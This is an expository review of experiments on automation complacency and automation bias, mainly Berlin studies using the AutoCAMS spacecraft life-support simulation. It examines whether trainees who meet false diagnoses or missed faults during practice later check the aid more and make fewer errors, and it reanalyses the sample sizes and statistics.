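# Experiencing Automation Failures in Practice as Protection Against Later Complacency

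## Why practice with a faultless aid leaves people unprepared

An automated aid alerts a person to a problem, diagnoses it or recommends an action. Some aids use AI, but many do not. Pilots, plant operators and doctors work with these aids, which are right most of the time. However, people tend to stop checking a reliable aid, and when it fails they follow its wrong advice or overlook what it missed. Psychologists have studied this problem since the early 1990s, often with aviation in mind. One remedy they have tried is failure exposure, which means letting a person experience one or more real failures of the aid during practice or early use, in the hope that the person will keep checking it afterwards.

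A car's tyre-pressure warning illustrates the main terms. Suppose a dashboard light comes on when a tyre is soft, and a display shows which one. The owner used to check the tyres with a gauge every month, but stopped after two years of correct warnings. If sensors can fail and a soft tyre is dangerous, the owner is showing complacency, which means checking or monitoring an aid less than its possible failures warrant. One morning a sensor dies, the light stays off, and the owner drives onto the motorway on a soft tyre. The owner has made an omission error, which is a failure to notice a problem because the aid gave no alert. The aid's failure to report any fault is called a miss. On another morning the display shows the front left tyre when the soft one is at the back, and the owner pumps up the front left and leaves. Following an aid's advice when it is wrong, as the owner does here, is a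 commission error. The aid's failure in this case is a false diagnosis, in which it reports a fault but gives the wrong cause, or here the wrong tyre.

Automation bias is the broader habit of relying on an aid's output instead of finding and weighing information oneself. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report on research for NASA, treats omission and commission errors as the two main results of this bias. By her definition, a person can make a commission error by following the aid without looking at the other evidence, or by looking at it and following the aid anyway. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the term to people who rely too much on AI systems.

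Trust is an attitude, a belief about how good the aid is, whereas checking is behaviour. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people and checking by recording what they look at. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) measured both in an experiment with 88 engineering students, using a ten-point trust rating and a log of which readings each student opened. Trust and checking often rise and fall together, but they need not. The car owner may think poorly of the sensor and still leave the gauge in the drawer, because it is raining and the train leaves in twenty minutes.

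Skitka's first study suggests that people can rely too heavily on an aid without overestimating its reliability. Eighty undergraduates flew a simple simulated aircraft, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The experimenters warned these students that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges were always right. On six of the 100 events the aid gave no prompt, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six, against 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these. Yet they put the aid's reliability at about 81 per cent when it was really 94. They gave that estimate after the failures, so it is weak evidence of what they believed at the start, but it is still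 hard to explain their errors by an inflated opinion of the aid.

The aid also improved performance. Students who used it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it. Any remedy for complacency has to preserve that benefit.

### Why reliable aids invite less checking

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the experiments on automation complacency and automation bias and explained both mainly in terms of attention. Complacency appears when a person has several tasks to do at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Attention drifts to the manual tasks because they won't get done otherwise, while the automated task seems to run without help.

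Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, summarise several findings that fit this account. In one early experiment, people with several tasks were most complacent when the automation was highly and constantly reliable, but its reliability made no difference to people with only one task. Eye-tracking studies found that people who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. Complacency persisted even when two research teams moved that part to the middle of the screen, where it was hard to avoid. Workload also helps explain how people can check an aid less while their trust in it stays low, because other tasks take up their attention.

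Merritt and colleagues note that moving attention to the manual task can be rational when the aid is very reliable, since every check takes time from something else. Whether a given amount of checking counts as complacent therefore depends on how much checking the situation calls for. Some researchers have instead inferred complacency from a missed failure, which is circular. An owner who stops using the gauge and never has a soft tyre may have been sensible or merely lucky, and the outcome alone doesn't show which.

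The other half of the explanation is that skipping a check rarely has bad consequences. Reichenbach and colleagues describe a self-reinforcing process in which the aid gives good advice, the user trusts it more and puts less effort into checking, nothing bad happens, and the saved effort encourages the user to check less again. The more reliable the aid, the less often a skipped check causes harm. Someone who never checked an aid with 94 per cent correct instructions would suffer no consequences 94 times in 100.

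In ordinary practice the aid is faultless, so a trainee who verifies every diagnosis gets the same results as one who verifies none, and probably takes longer. Such practice teaches people how to use the aid, but it also rewards them for not checking it. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. On this account, there is little reason to expect practice to overcome complacency if it only gives people more correct advice.

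### What failures in practice have to beat

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey explain why experiencing automation failures during training should reduce complacency. Earlier studies had found that even a single failure can sharply reduce a person's trust in an automated system. If excessive trust causes complacency, then failures during training should remove that cause. The reasoning is weakest in assuming that lower trust changes behaviour, because people can distrust an aid and still not check it. A drop in trust ratings would therefore not show that the training works, so experimenters have to record whether people check more and err less.

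Researchers also have to choose the right comparison group. Suppose one group experiences failures in practice and another is told nothing about them. If the first group then checks the aid more, this could be because its members know that the aid can fail or because they have experienced a failure. If knowledge alone explains the difference, practicing with failures is unnecessary, because a sentence in the manual could supply the same knowledge. A fair comparison group would therefore be warned that the aid can fail but would not experience failures in practice.

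Bahner and colleagues told all 24 of their engineering students that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. Half of them, the experience group, then met failures in practice, while the other half, the information group, practised with an aid that made no mistakes. The comparison is not perfectly clean, because trainees who met a failure also got extra practice at sorting it out by hand. But everyone had already spent a full session learning to find and manage faults without the aid, which should limit the effect of that extra practice.

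There were good reasons to doubt that the warning would be enough. Skitka's students had one and still followed most of the aid's wrong instructions. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither instructions nor training can prevent automation bias. If that is right, failure exposure can't prevent it either, since it is a kind of training. But an operator who makes the error half as often is still a good deal safer, so the question is whether failure exposure can make the error less frequent.

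The students in Skitka's study met a dozen failures during the experiment and kept making errors. Many of them may never have realised that the aid had failed, in which case the failures could hardly have taught them to check it.

### The simulated spacecraft

The main experiments come from a group at the Berlin Institute of Technology and use one task, AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. It was developed from an earlier program, the Cabin Air Management System, which researchers wrote to study how stress affects complex work. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) give the fullest account of the revised version, AutoCAMS 2.0, in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*.

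Five subsystems keep the cabin habitable by controlling oxygen, nitrogen (which sets the cabin pressure), carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. They normally run automatically and keep every value within a target range. Occasionally one of nine possible faults occurs in the oxygen or nitrogen subsystem, such as a blocked valve, a leaking valve, a valve stuck open or a defective sensor. A red master alarm then comes on and a clock starts. The operator has to work out the cause and choose the matching repair order from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator controls the affected subsystem by hand. The light turns green if the order was right. Otherwise it stays red, and the operator must keep controlling the subsystem manually until a correct repair is complete.

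The aid is AFIRA, short for Automated Fault Identification and Recovery Agent. When the alarm comes on, AFIRA displays a diagnosis. Depending on the version, it stops there, adds a list of actions for the operator to take, or carries out the whole procedure itself once the operator confirms.

The operator can always check the simulation's raw data: how full the oxygen and nitrogen tanks are, how fast each gas is flowing, and a graph of recent values for every subsystem. To see a reading, the operator has to click on a tank, a flow meter or a graph, and the reading disappears after 10 seconds. This is a little artificial, but it means that every look at the raw data is deliberate and recorded in the log. In most control rooms, a researcher would have to guess from eye movements what the operator had checked.

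The operator also has two side tasks throughout. Once a minute, the operator must write down the carbon dioxide value. About twice a minute, at unpredictable moments, a "communication link" icon appears, and the operator must click it as fast as possible. These tasks compete for the operator's attention, a condition that Parasuraman and Manzey consider necessary for complacency.

In the 2012 experiments, the students first spent several hours learning to diagnose the faults by hand and had to pass a test before continuing. So any student who later accepted a wrong diagnosis had already shown that they could diagnose faults without the aid.

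### Scoring a check

The researchers determined in advance which checks an operator needs to confirm or reject each diagnosis. The simplest faults need two readings, and moderately complex ones need three or four. The most complex need two readings and two trial interventions in the system, because the readings alone leave two diagnoses possible. The verification score is the share of these readings and interventions that the person opened or carried out before acting on the diagnosis.

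Suppose AFIRA reports a leaking oxygen valve. Checking this diagnosis takes four readings: the oxygen tank level, the oxygen flow, the oxygen history graph and the nitrogen flow. The operator opens the first three and sends the repair order.

Verification score = needed readings opened ÷ readings needed = 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75

Opening the temperature graph as well would not raise the score, since it is not one of the four. Opening the nitrogen flow a minute later, after the repair has started, would not raise it either, because only what is opened between the alarm and the first repair order counts. A score of 1 means a complete check, and 0 means no check.

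Comparisons between experiments depend on which readings were counted. Bahner and colleagues counted all the readings relevant to a diagnosis, whereas the main measure in the later work covers only those strictly necessary to confirm or reject it. Manzey and colleagues computed both for the 42 students who used AFIRA in their first experiment. Over three 40-minute blocks in which AFIRA's diagnoses were correct, the students opened fewer and fewer of the readings that were relevant but not necessary, while still opening about 93.5 per cent of the necessary ones. The researchers interpret this as efficient pruning, which is quite different from steadily giving up checking. The share fell when checking took more effort, from 97.6 per cent when two readings were enough to 91.1 per cent for faults that also required interventions.

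A group average can also hide differences between people. A mean of 0.75 could come from a group in which everyone skips a quarter of the readings, or from one in which three people in four check everything and the fourth checks nothing. In the worked example, the score is the same whether the unopened reading agreed with the other three or was the only one that would have exposed the aid's mistake.

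The score's more serious limit is that it records what a person opened, not whether they took it in. The same experiment illustrates this. All 42 students had practised with an AFIRA that was always right, and all had been explicitly warned to check its diagnoses. After 18 correct diagnoses in a row, AFIRA gave a false one, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. The fault was not especially hard to identify, since 13 of the 14 students who worked without any aid identified it correctly. Nobody met a failure in practice, so the experiment cannot show whether that would have helped, but it does show that a warning and faultless practice can leave otherwise well-trained people badly prepared.

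Of the 18 students who followed the false diagnosis, only 7 had skipped a needed reading. The other 11 had opened every reading that contradicted AFIRA and still sent the wrong repair order. In the log, students who caught the false diagnosis spent noticeably longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who followed it spent the same time per reading as usual. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the students who followed it were still opening the readings but had stopped paying attention to what they saw, an effect they call "looking-but-not-seeing".

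A second experiment tested the idea with 88 students. The simulation stopped as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a false diagnosis, and the student was asked what the readings had been. Eleven students had accepted it, and five of those had a perfect score. Only one of the five could report the contradictory evidence correctly. Three others said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if AFIRA were right, although they had opened that reading shortly before and it was far below normal.

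## Practising with an aid that gives wrong diagnoses

The Berlin group first tried failure exposure with false diagnoses in an experiment with 24 participants. Manzey, Bahner and Hüper presented the experiment at a human factors conference in 2006 and published the full account in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies* in 2008. Later papers sometimes cite the conference report and sometimes the journal article, so readers can mistake one small experiment for two.

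The participants supervised the simulated spacecraft with the version of AFIRA that adds a list of actions to its diagnosis. While the 12 people in the experience group were learning to use the aid, it occasionally gave a wrong diagnosis. For the 12 people in the information group, AFIRA was always right during training, and they were told only that failures might occur. In the test phase that followed, AFIRA worked properly for some time and then unexpectedly gave both groups a wrong diagnosis.

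False diagnoses are convenient for practice because a trainee who accepts one finds within a minute or so that the repair has not worked. A trainee can overlook a miss entirely, so when Bahner and colleagues later used misses in practice, they had to ask trainees to write down every fault they noticed and then tell them how many they had caught.

As Manzey and colleagues note, this was the first experiment to measure complacency with a verification score. The score is strict, since accepting any diagnosis without a full check counts as a shortfall, however reliable the aid has been. Checks in AutoCAMS take little time or effort. In the first of the 2012 experiments, the 42 students with an aid opened nearly all the necessary readings and still sent the correct repair order, on average, within half a minute of the alarm. Expecting a full check every time would be unreasonable if checks were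 slow or laborious, but it seems fair when they are this quick and a crew's oxygen is at stake.

### More checking when the aid reports a fault

The main finding is that the experience group checked AFIRA's diagnoses more thoroughly in the test phase than the information group did, and the difference was statistically significant. The information group also knew that the aid could fail, so a warning alone cannot explain the extra checking.

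The size of the difference is less certain than its direction. Neither the article's abstract nor the authors' later summaries give a figure, and a sample of 24 people was too small for a precise estimate. With two groups of 12, an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.2 standard deviations, which would put the average member of the experience group above nearly nine in ten of the information group. Smaller effects usually go undetected in experiments like this, and those that do reach significance tend to look bigger than they are, because only the larger estimates pass the test.

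The researchers also looked at what people did while AFIRA showed no fault. An operator who worries that the aid might miss a fault should check tank levels and flow readings during these periods too. The experience group did this no more than the information group. Similarly, the car owner from the earlier example would fetch the gauge whenever the display named a tyre, but would drive off without checking whenever the light was off.

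In their paper on misses, Bahner and colleagues describe this second result as exploratory and warn that it has no clear-cut interpretation. With so few people, a moderate increase in checking could easily have gone undetected. Still, their own study of 24 students makes the result more believable, because practice with misses did increase checking during quiet periods, so such checking can evidently rise, at least when practice includes the right kind of failure.

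If the result holds, a false diagnosis makes people wary of the function that failed rather than of the whole machine. Bahner and colleagues point out that this contradicts an earlier process-control study by Muir and Moray (1996), who found that distrust spread from one function of a system to another. It fits better with a distinction Joachim Meyer drew for simple warning systems between compliance, which means acting when the warning comes on, and reliance, which means taking no precautions while it stays off. On this reading, false diagnoses in practice made people more careful about complying with AFIRA but didn't change how much they relied on it when it gave no warning. A trainer who wants operators to be careful about both would have to let them experience missed warnings as well as false diagnoses.

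### Being told and finding out

One possible reason a false diagnosis taught people more than a warning is that it gave them a better idea of how often the aid fails. "Failures may occur" is compatible with one wrong diagnosis in ten and with one in ten thousand, and a trainee who has just watched the aid get everything right may reasonably assume something near the second. Someone who has met a couple of false diagnoses in a short training session will expect more of them. If so, the experience group checked more because it had different information about the failure rate, and a warning that "about one diagnosis in five will be wrong" might have worked as well.

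Another possibility is that the failure makes checking useful. With a faultless aid, checking makes no difference to the result. When the aid first gives a false diagnosis, a trainee who checks it avoids a wasted repair, and one who doesn't has to keep the subsystem stable by hand while looking for the real cause. A warning can describe this consequence, but a trainee with a faultless aid never experiences it.

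Another possible explanation is that participants who meet a false diagnosis in training guess that the experiment is about false diagnoses, and so check more carefully for the rest of the session. Real operators who meet a failure on a training day may not be as suspicious during an ordinary shift.

The experiment cannot separate these explanations. A third group that heard the actual failure rate but practised with a faultless aid would have helped. If that group had checked as much as the experience group, trainers could tell trainees the failure rate instead of staging failures.

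A more forceful warning seems unlikely to be enough. Clegg, Vieane and colleagues (2014), in *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance*, trained people on a simulated process-control task and varied the instructions so that some participants felt more engaged and accountable than others. After several routine faults, the diagnostic aid failed just as a new fault occurred. Diagnosis and fault management became significantly worse, and the instructions made comparatively little difference. But the participants lost an aid they had been using, which is a different problem from having an aid that gives the wrong answer. The result is therefore limited evidence about commission errors, though it suggests that asking people to pay attention does little to prepare them for a failure.

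### Five people followed the wrong diagnosis

More checking is only useful if it leads to fewer mistakes. The experiment shows that failure exposure reduced complacency, but the evidence that it also reduced commission errors is much weaker.

According to Manzey and colleagues, 21 per cent of the participants (five of 24) followed the wrong diagnosis in the test phase. Judging the training requires knowing how many of the five had practised with failures, but neither the article's abstract nor the group's later summaries give this number. Manzey and colleagues do write that people who had never experienced a failure of the aid had a stronger tendency to rely on its diagnoses without verifying them properly, but this is the complacency result again.

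The researchers set out to study both commission errors and complacency. In their later papers, they credit the training with reducing complacency but claim nothing about errors. A clear difference in errors would have been an obvious result to report, so the omission suggests that they most likely found no significant difference.

In any case, an experiment of this size could hardly have found one. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. There are 42,504 ways to pick the five people who make the error out of 24. In 792 of them, all five belong to the information group, and in another 792 all five belong to the experience group. If the training had no effect, then, a split of five to nothing in either direction would occur with this probability:

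(792 + 792) ÷ 42,504 = 0.037

That is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. No other split comes near it.

| Errors in the information group | Errors in the experience group | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0.04 |
| 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0.32 |
| 3 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 1.00 |

In the middle row, four errors against one would mean that 33 per cent of the information group and only 8 per cent of the experience group followed the wrong diagnosis. A training method that really cut errors by three quarters would be very valuable to safety managers, but this experiment could not have distinguished such a result from chance.

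If failure exposure truly halves the risk, from 28 per cent to 14 per cent, two groups of 12 would produce about five errors between them, as this experiment did. But only about one in nine experiments with five errors would have all five in one group, the split needed for significance. Researchers would need roughly 130 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a halving. So if the 2008 experiment found no significant difference in errors, that is very weak evidence against the training.

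Error rates from other experiments in the same laboratory cannot show how the errors in the 2008 experiment were divided between the two groups, because the rates vary too much, even on nearly the same task. In the first of the 2012 experiments, 18 of 42 students (43 per cent) followed the false diagnosis. At that rate, the 12 people outside the experience group would have made about five errors, and the experience group none. Reichenbach and colleagues found a rate of only 20 per cent among 44 students who had not met a failure before, which would give the 12 people two or three errors and the experience group the rest. In the study of misses, where nobody practised with false diagnoses, 74 per cent of 23 students followed one. That rate would give about nine errors among the 12 people, more than the whole 2008 experiment produced.

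### From checking to catching the error

The experiment gives one indirect reason to expect fewer errors after this training. The people who followed the wrong diagnosis tended to be more complacent than those who didn't. If practice with failures makes people check more, and people who check more are less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis, the training should reduce errors.

Both steps are plausible, but the second rests on only five people who made the error. It also compares different people. Those who habitually open every reading may catch the wrong diagnosis because they are more conscientious or understand the oxygen system better. Training a less capable operator to open the same readings might not produce the same success.

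The "looking-but-not-seeing" effect is another reason for caution. Practice with failures might correct it by showing people what a contradiction between the aid and the readings looks like. It might also teach them to click through the full list of readings more dutifully, which would raise their scores without improving their judgement. Incomplete checking also does not always lead to an error. The 2008 abstract describes commission errors as a possible but not inevitable consequence of complacency.

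The claim that this kind of practice reduces errors therefore depends on later work. In an experiment with 88 people, Reichenbach and colleagues found fewer commission errors among students who had experienced one early automation failure.

### Does the 2010 review contradict the experiment?

Two years after the journal article, Manzey and Raja Parasuraman concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". In the 2008 abstract, Manzey and his co-authors had called failure exposure during training a suitable way to reduce the risk of complacency. Manzey helped write both, so they probably do not flatly contradict each other.

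The word "prevented" creates part of the apparent conflict, because the 2008 abstract already includes the caveat that the training might not remove the risk completely.

The experiment showed a reduction in complacency, while Parasuraman and Manzey make the narrower claim that "simple practice" cannot overcome it. The information group had simple practice in the plainest sense, because it practised with a faultless aid. The experience group practised with an aid that sometimes misled it, and this increased checking. That finding is compatible with the claim that simple practice is not enough.

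The review's broader claim is about how training of any kind affects automation bias. If automation bias means only the errors people make, the 2008 experiment hardly tests this claim, because five errors among 24 people are too few to show whether the training worked. But the term also covers neglecting to search for information oneself, which the verification score measures directly. The experience group searched more, so in this respect the experiment counts against the review's claim if it means that training makes no difference at all.

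The review's conclusion is better supported for instructions than for practice that includes failures. In the Berlin experiments, some people who had received only a warning and faultless practice later followed wrong diagnoses, in some cases nearly half the people. "Cannot be prevented" is probably still true of practice that includes failures, since 2 of the 44 students in the 2010 experiment who had already met a false diagnosis followed another one. But the review does not show that such practice is useless.

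## Practising with an aid that misses faults

The Berlin group also tested practice with an aid that missed faults. Bahner and colleagues ran the experiment with 24 engineering students who had never used AutoCAMS. One student ignored the prescribed fault-detection procedure, so the researchers excluded him and analysed the other 23.

Each student attended two four-hour sessions on different days. In the first, they learned to find and manage faults by hand. In the second, they learned to use AFIRA, practised with it for an hour and then took the test. The practice hour had three 20-minute units and ten faults. AFIRA reported and correctly diagnosed all ten faults for the information group but only eight for the experience group, and it did not report the other two.

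To make sure that every trainee eventually learned of these misses, the experimenter asked them to write down every fault, then checked their records after each unit and told them how well they had done. If a unit contained four faults and a trainee had listed three, the feedback would reveal a fault that both AFIRA and the trainee had missed. A trainee who spotted the unannounced fault without help hardly needed the feedback, having just watched a value drift while AFIRA showed nothing.

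The records complicate the comparison a little, because Bahner and colleagues mention them only in connection with the misses and do not say whether the information group kept them too. If it didn't, the experience group also spent an hour being graded on spotting faults, which might by itself make people more watchful. Either way, the experiment tested misses combined with feedback, and staging misses without mentioning them afterwards would be a different method that would probably have a weaker effect.

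### Fourteen faults in 100 minutes

The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults, in the same order for everyone.

| Fault | What AFIRA did | Errors in the experience group | Errors in the information group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | Reported and diagnosed each correctly | – | – |
| 10 | Missed the fault | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| 11 and 12 | Reported and diagnosed each correctly | – | – |
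| 13 | Missed the fault | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | 2 of 9 (22.2%) |
| 14 | Gave a false diagnosis | 8 or 9 people | 8 or 9 people (17 of 23 overall, 74%) |

When AFIRA missed a fault, the student had to notice the problem and click an alarm icon. The researchers counted an omission error if the student had not done so before a value passed the outer limit of its target range, so a student who noticed slightly too late counted the same as one who never noticed.

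The paper gives only percentages, so the numbers of people in the table are inferred from them. They add up to less than 23, with two students missing at fault 10 and three at fault 13, and the paper does not explain why. As reported, the difference at the first miss has a two-sided p-value of about 0.009 on Fisher's exact test. Because the groups are small, this would rise to about 0.04, which is still significant but only just, if both missing students had gone against the pattern by catching the fault in the information group or overlooking it in the experience group.

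### More looking in quiet periods

To measure complacency about missed alerts, the researchers counted how often students opened a reading in the last two minutes before each of the first nine faults, while AFIRA was reporting nothing. The experience group opened 19.06 readings a minute, about a third more than the information group's 14.43. Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first three of these faults and the last three, so there is no sign that the experience group's extra checking declined over nine correct alerts in a row.

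The difference only just reached statistical significance. The test result in the paper implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of almost nothing to about nine requests a minute, which is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. The extra looking is probably real, but it could be trivial or very large.

Counting requests is also cruder than the verification score. The paper sets no standard for how much checking a quiet period requires, so it is hard to say that 14 requests a minute is too few. The information group opened a reading about every four seconds, yet eight out of ten people in it overlooked the first missed fault.

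The students who caught that fault also did not differ significantly from those who overlooked it in how much they had looked at the readings earlier. The sample may have been too small to show a link, or the number of readings people open may matter less than which ones they open and whether they take them in. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that practice with misses reduced omission errors at the first miss, and fair evidence that it increased looking, but it does not establish that the extra looking prevented the errors. The paper also reports nothing about the two side tasks, so the extra looking may have worsened performance on them.

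### One miss during the test closed the gap

By the second miss, at fault 13, the experience group had lost its advantage because the information group had improved from eight errors among ten people to two among nine. The experience group's own error rate had not changed.

The likelier explanation for the information group's improvement is that its members learned from fault 10 what the experience group had learned in practice. Bahner and colleagues interpret the result this way, as further evidence of the direct effect of experiencing a failure. The information group had known from the start that AFIRA could fail, but most of its members still overlooked the first miss. After that experience, most of them caught the next one. Fault 13 may instead have been easier to notice than fault 10, but then the experience group should have improved too. It made two errors both times, although it had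 less room to improve.

The training's measured benefit was also limited to the first miss, after which the untrained group did about as well. That benefit can still be large, because the first missed fault on a real spacecraft might be a serious oxygen leak, and it is better to learn in a simulator that the aid can miss faults.

An untrained operator can learn from a miss on the job only after discovering it. The paper mentions no feedback during the test, so students who overlooked fault 10 presumably noticed when a value went out of range. In other jobs, the consequences may take months to appear, or may never reach the person who overlooked the problem. A radiographer whose software fails to mark a small tumour might not find out until the patient returns, if at all.

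The results also don't show that the two groups had become equally safe. With two errors among 11 people and two among nine, the true difference could be more than 30 percentage points in either direction. Only two correctly handled faults came between the misses, so the lesson from the first miss was still fresh.

### Complying with alerts and relying on silence

Practice with misses did not make students check AFIRA's diagnoses more thoroughly. Over the first nine faults, students opened on average about 60 per cent of the relevant readings before sending a repair order, and the groups did not differ significantly. At fault 14, the two groups also followed the false diagnosis about equally often.

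Bahner and colleagues had predicted this. In their earlier experiment, participants who practised with false diagnoses checked diagnoses more but did not look more during quiet periods, and the group expected misses to have the opposite effect. The group also drew on Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance from *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004).

Whether an operator should comply with an alert depends on how often alerts are right, and whether to rely on the aid's silence depends on how often silence is right. These two rates can differ, as the experience group's hour of practice shows. If each of the ten faults began in a different minute, AFIRA gave an alert in eight of the 60 minutes and was silent in the other 52, including two in which a new fault began.

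Share of alerts that were right = 8 ÷ 8 = 1

Share of silent minutes that were right = 50 ÷ 52 = 0.96

For the information group, both shares were 1. A trainee who drew the right conclusion from two misses would check the system more when there were no alerts and still trust the alerts, which is roughly what the experience group did. Bahner and colleagues consider it desirable for people to distinguish between a device's functions in this way. But the aid's diagnoses may also be unreliable, and a trainee who has only seen the aid miss faults has seen no evidence of that.

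AFIRA does not fit Meyer's distinction exactly. A simple warning light can fail by staying off when there is a problem or by coming on when there isn't. AFIRA never raised a false alarm in this experiment. At fault 14 something really was broken, so it was right to respond to the alarm but a mistake to accept the cause that AFIRA named.

This difference may explain why false diagnoses and false alarms seem to affect people differently. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 undergraduates track a target with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. A quarter of them had no aid. The rest had one that announced failures aloud, which was perfect for one group, missed 32 of the 40 failures for another, and gave 32 false alarms for a third. When the miss-prone aid announced a failure, students responded as fast as those with the perfect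 aid (0.37 seconds against 0.41), so the misses had no detectable effect on compliance. Students whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to true alerts. They also tracked the target less well while the aid was silent, apparently because they kept checking the gauge.

Berlin trainees who met false diagnoses in practice showed no sign of looking more in quiet periods, although by analogy they should have. But a false diagnosis still comes with a correct alarm, so it gives trainees little reason to doubt the alarm itself. The comparison also needs some caution, because Dixon and colleagues told students in advance which kind of error their aid would make, whereas the Berlin trainees had to work it out from two examples.

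### Was the experiment too small to detect wider protection?

Perhaps practice with misses did make students somewhat warier of diagnoses, but 23 people were too few to show it. A significant effect on one measure and a non-significant effect on another do not prove that the effects differ. Researchers have to compare the two effects directly to show that, and Bahner and colleagues report no such test. This omission is common, and according to *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences*, researchers asking whether a treatment affects males and females differently made the direct comparison only 29 per cent of the time.

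The experiment could also easily have missed an effect on the checking of diagnoses. The difference in quiet-period looking was about 0.9 standard deviations. If practice with misses had increased the checking of diagnoses by the same amount, an experiment of this size would have found a significant difference only about half the time.

The commission errors are an even weaker test. By fault 14, AFIRA had missed two faults during the test for everyone, and the experience group had already been exposed to two misses during practice. The comparison is therefore between people exposed to four misses and people exposed to two, and it cannot show how either group would have done with none. The figures for checking diagnoses avoid this problem because they stop at fault 9, before AFIRA had failed in the test.

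Still, the same sequence of events makes broad protection doubtful. All 23 students had been exposed to at least two misses by fault 14, yet 17 followed the false diagnosis. If misses made people wary of the aid as a whole, far fewer should have done so. In the laboratory's other experiments, 20 and 43 per cent of students who had met no earlier failure followed a false diagnosis. Those rates vary too much to suggest that misses make people more likely to accept false diagnoses, but they show no sign of a benefit either. Experiencing misses could still make people slightly warier of diagnoses.

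The individual results also favour a specific effect, because checking diagnoses predicted who would catch a false one and looking around in quiet periods did not. The six students who rejected the false diagnosis had opened 89 per cent of the relevant readings on the first nine faults, against 49 per cent for the 17 who followed it, a clear difference even in so small a sample. The two sets of students did not differ significantly in how much they looked around in quiet periods or in how many omission errors they made. Bahner and colleagues conclude that omission and commission errors are independent, which is too strong a claim for data from 23 people.

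### When distrust spreads from one device to another

Other researchers, however, have found that distrust of one aid can spread to another. Keller and Rice, in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people watch two gauges during a simulated drone flight, each gauge with its own aid. The aids differed in reliability, but an unreliable one also reduced people's trust in the other. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, describe later experiments with four and eight gauges that showed the same pattern. The four-gauge experiment used misses, so the spread is not limited to false alarms, although it was stronger with false alarms in the eight-gauge experiment.

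Rice and colleagues then asked 94 people online to rate their trust in an airliner's equipment. People who first imagined a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake had less trust in the masks, and also in the autopilot, flaps and landing gear, than people who imagined an uneventful flight. The result was the same in a second survey, of 120 people, about a hire car with a faulty fuel light. Both surveys used imagined events, and a passenger who feels uneasy about the landing gear cannot check it.

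The gauge experiments are harder to set aside because they recorded behaviour, but they may not contradict the Berlin result. Keller and Rice gave people several aids that did the same job, whereas AFIRA was a single aid with two jobs that take different skills, noticing a fault and naming its cause. Someone who finds that one alarm misses problems may reasonably suspect the alarm beside it, but people may carry distrust less readily between different functions of one device. None of these experiments tested that directly, and Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, still call it unresolved whether users judge automated subsystems separately or as one system.

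It is safer for trainers to assume that practice with one kind of failure will not protect against another. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function the aid performs, but they did not test this, since none of their trainees practised with both misses and false diagnoses. Practice with misses alone could leave out the more harmful kind of failure. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) let people get used to a faultless aid in a process-control simulation, then either removed its advice or made it wrong. Wrong advice reduced the accuracy of participants' diagnoses far more than missing advice did.

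## One early failure followed by five or twenty correct diagnoses

A trainee who sees the aid fail once and then get everything right for weeks has good reason to relax again. The Berlin group's next experiment on failure exposure therefore varied how many correct diagnoses followed an early false one. Reichenbach and colleagues first reported it in 2010, and Manzey and colleagues reported it again in 2012 as the second of their two experiments, so both papers describe the same 88 engineering students.

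Each student came in on three days. On the first, they spent about four hours learning to identify and repair seven faults by hand, and on the second they had to pass a 45-minute practical test. On the third, the experimenters introduced AFIRA in its most automated version, which carries out the whole repair once the operator confirms the diagnosis. AFIRA made no mistakes in the short practice trial that followed. The experimenters told the students that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check every diagnosis before confirming it.

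Then the work session began. The experimenters assigned the students at random to four schedules, with 22 students on each.

| Schedule | Start of the session | Next | End of the session | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, no early failure | – | 5 correct diagnoses | False diagnosis | 30 minutes |
| Short, early failure | False diagnosis | 5 correct diagnoses | False diagnosis | 30 minutes |
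| Long, no early failure | – | 20 correct diagnoses | False diagnosis | 2 hours |
| Long, early failure | False diagnosis | 20 correct diagnoses | False diagnosis | 2 hours |

The experimenters told all the students to expect five half-hour blocks, although none worked more than four. Students on the short schedules therefore started with the same expectations as the rest, and no student knew in advance which block would be the last.

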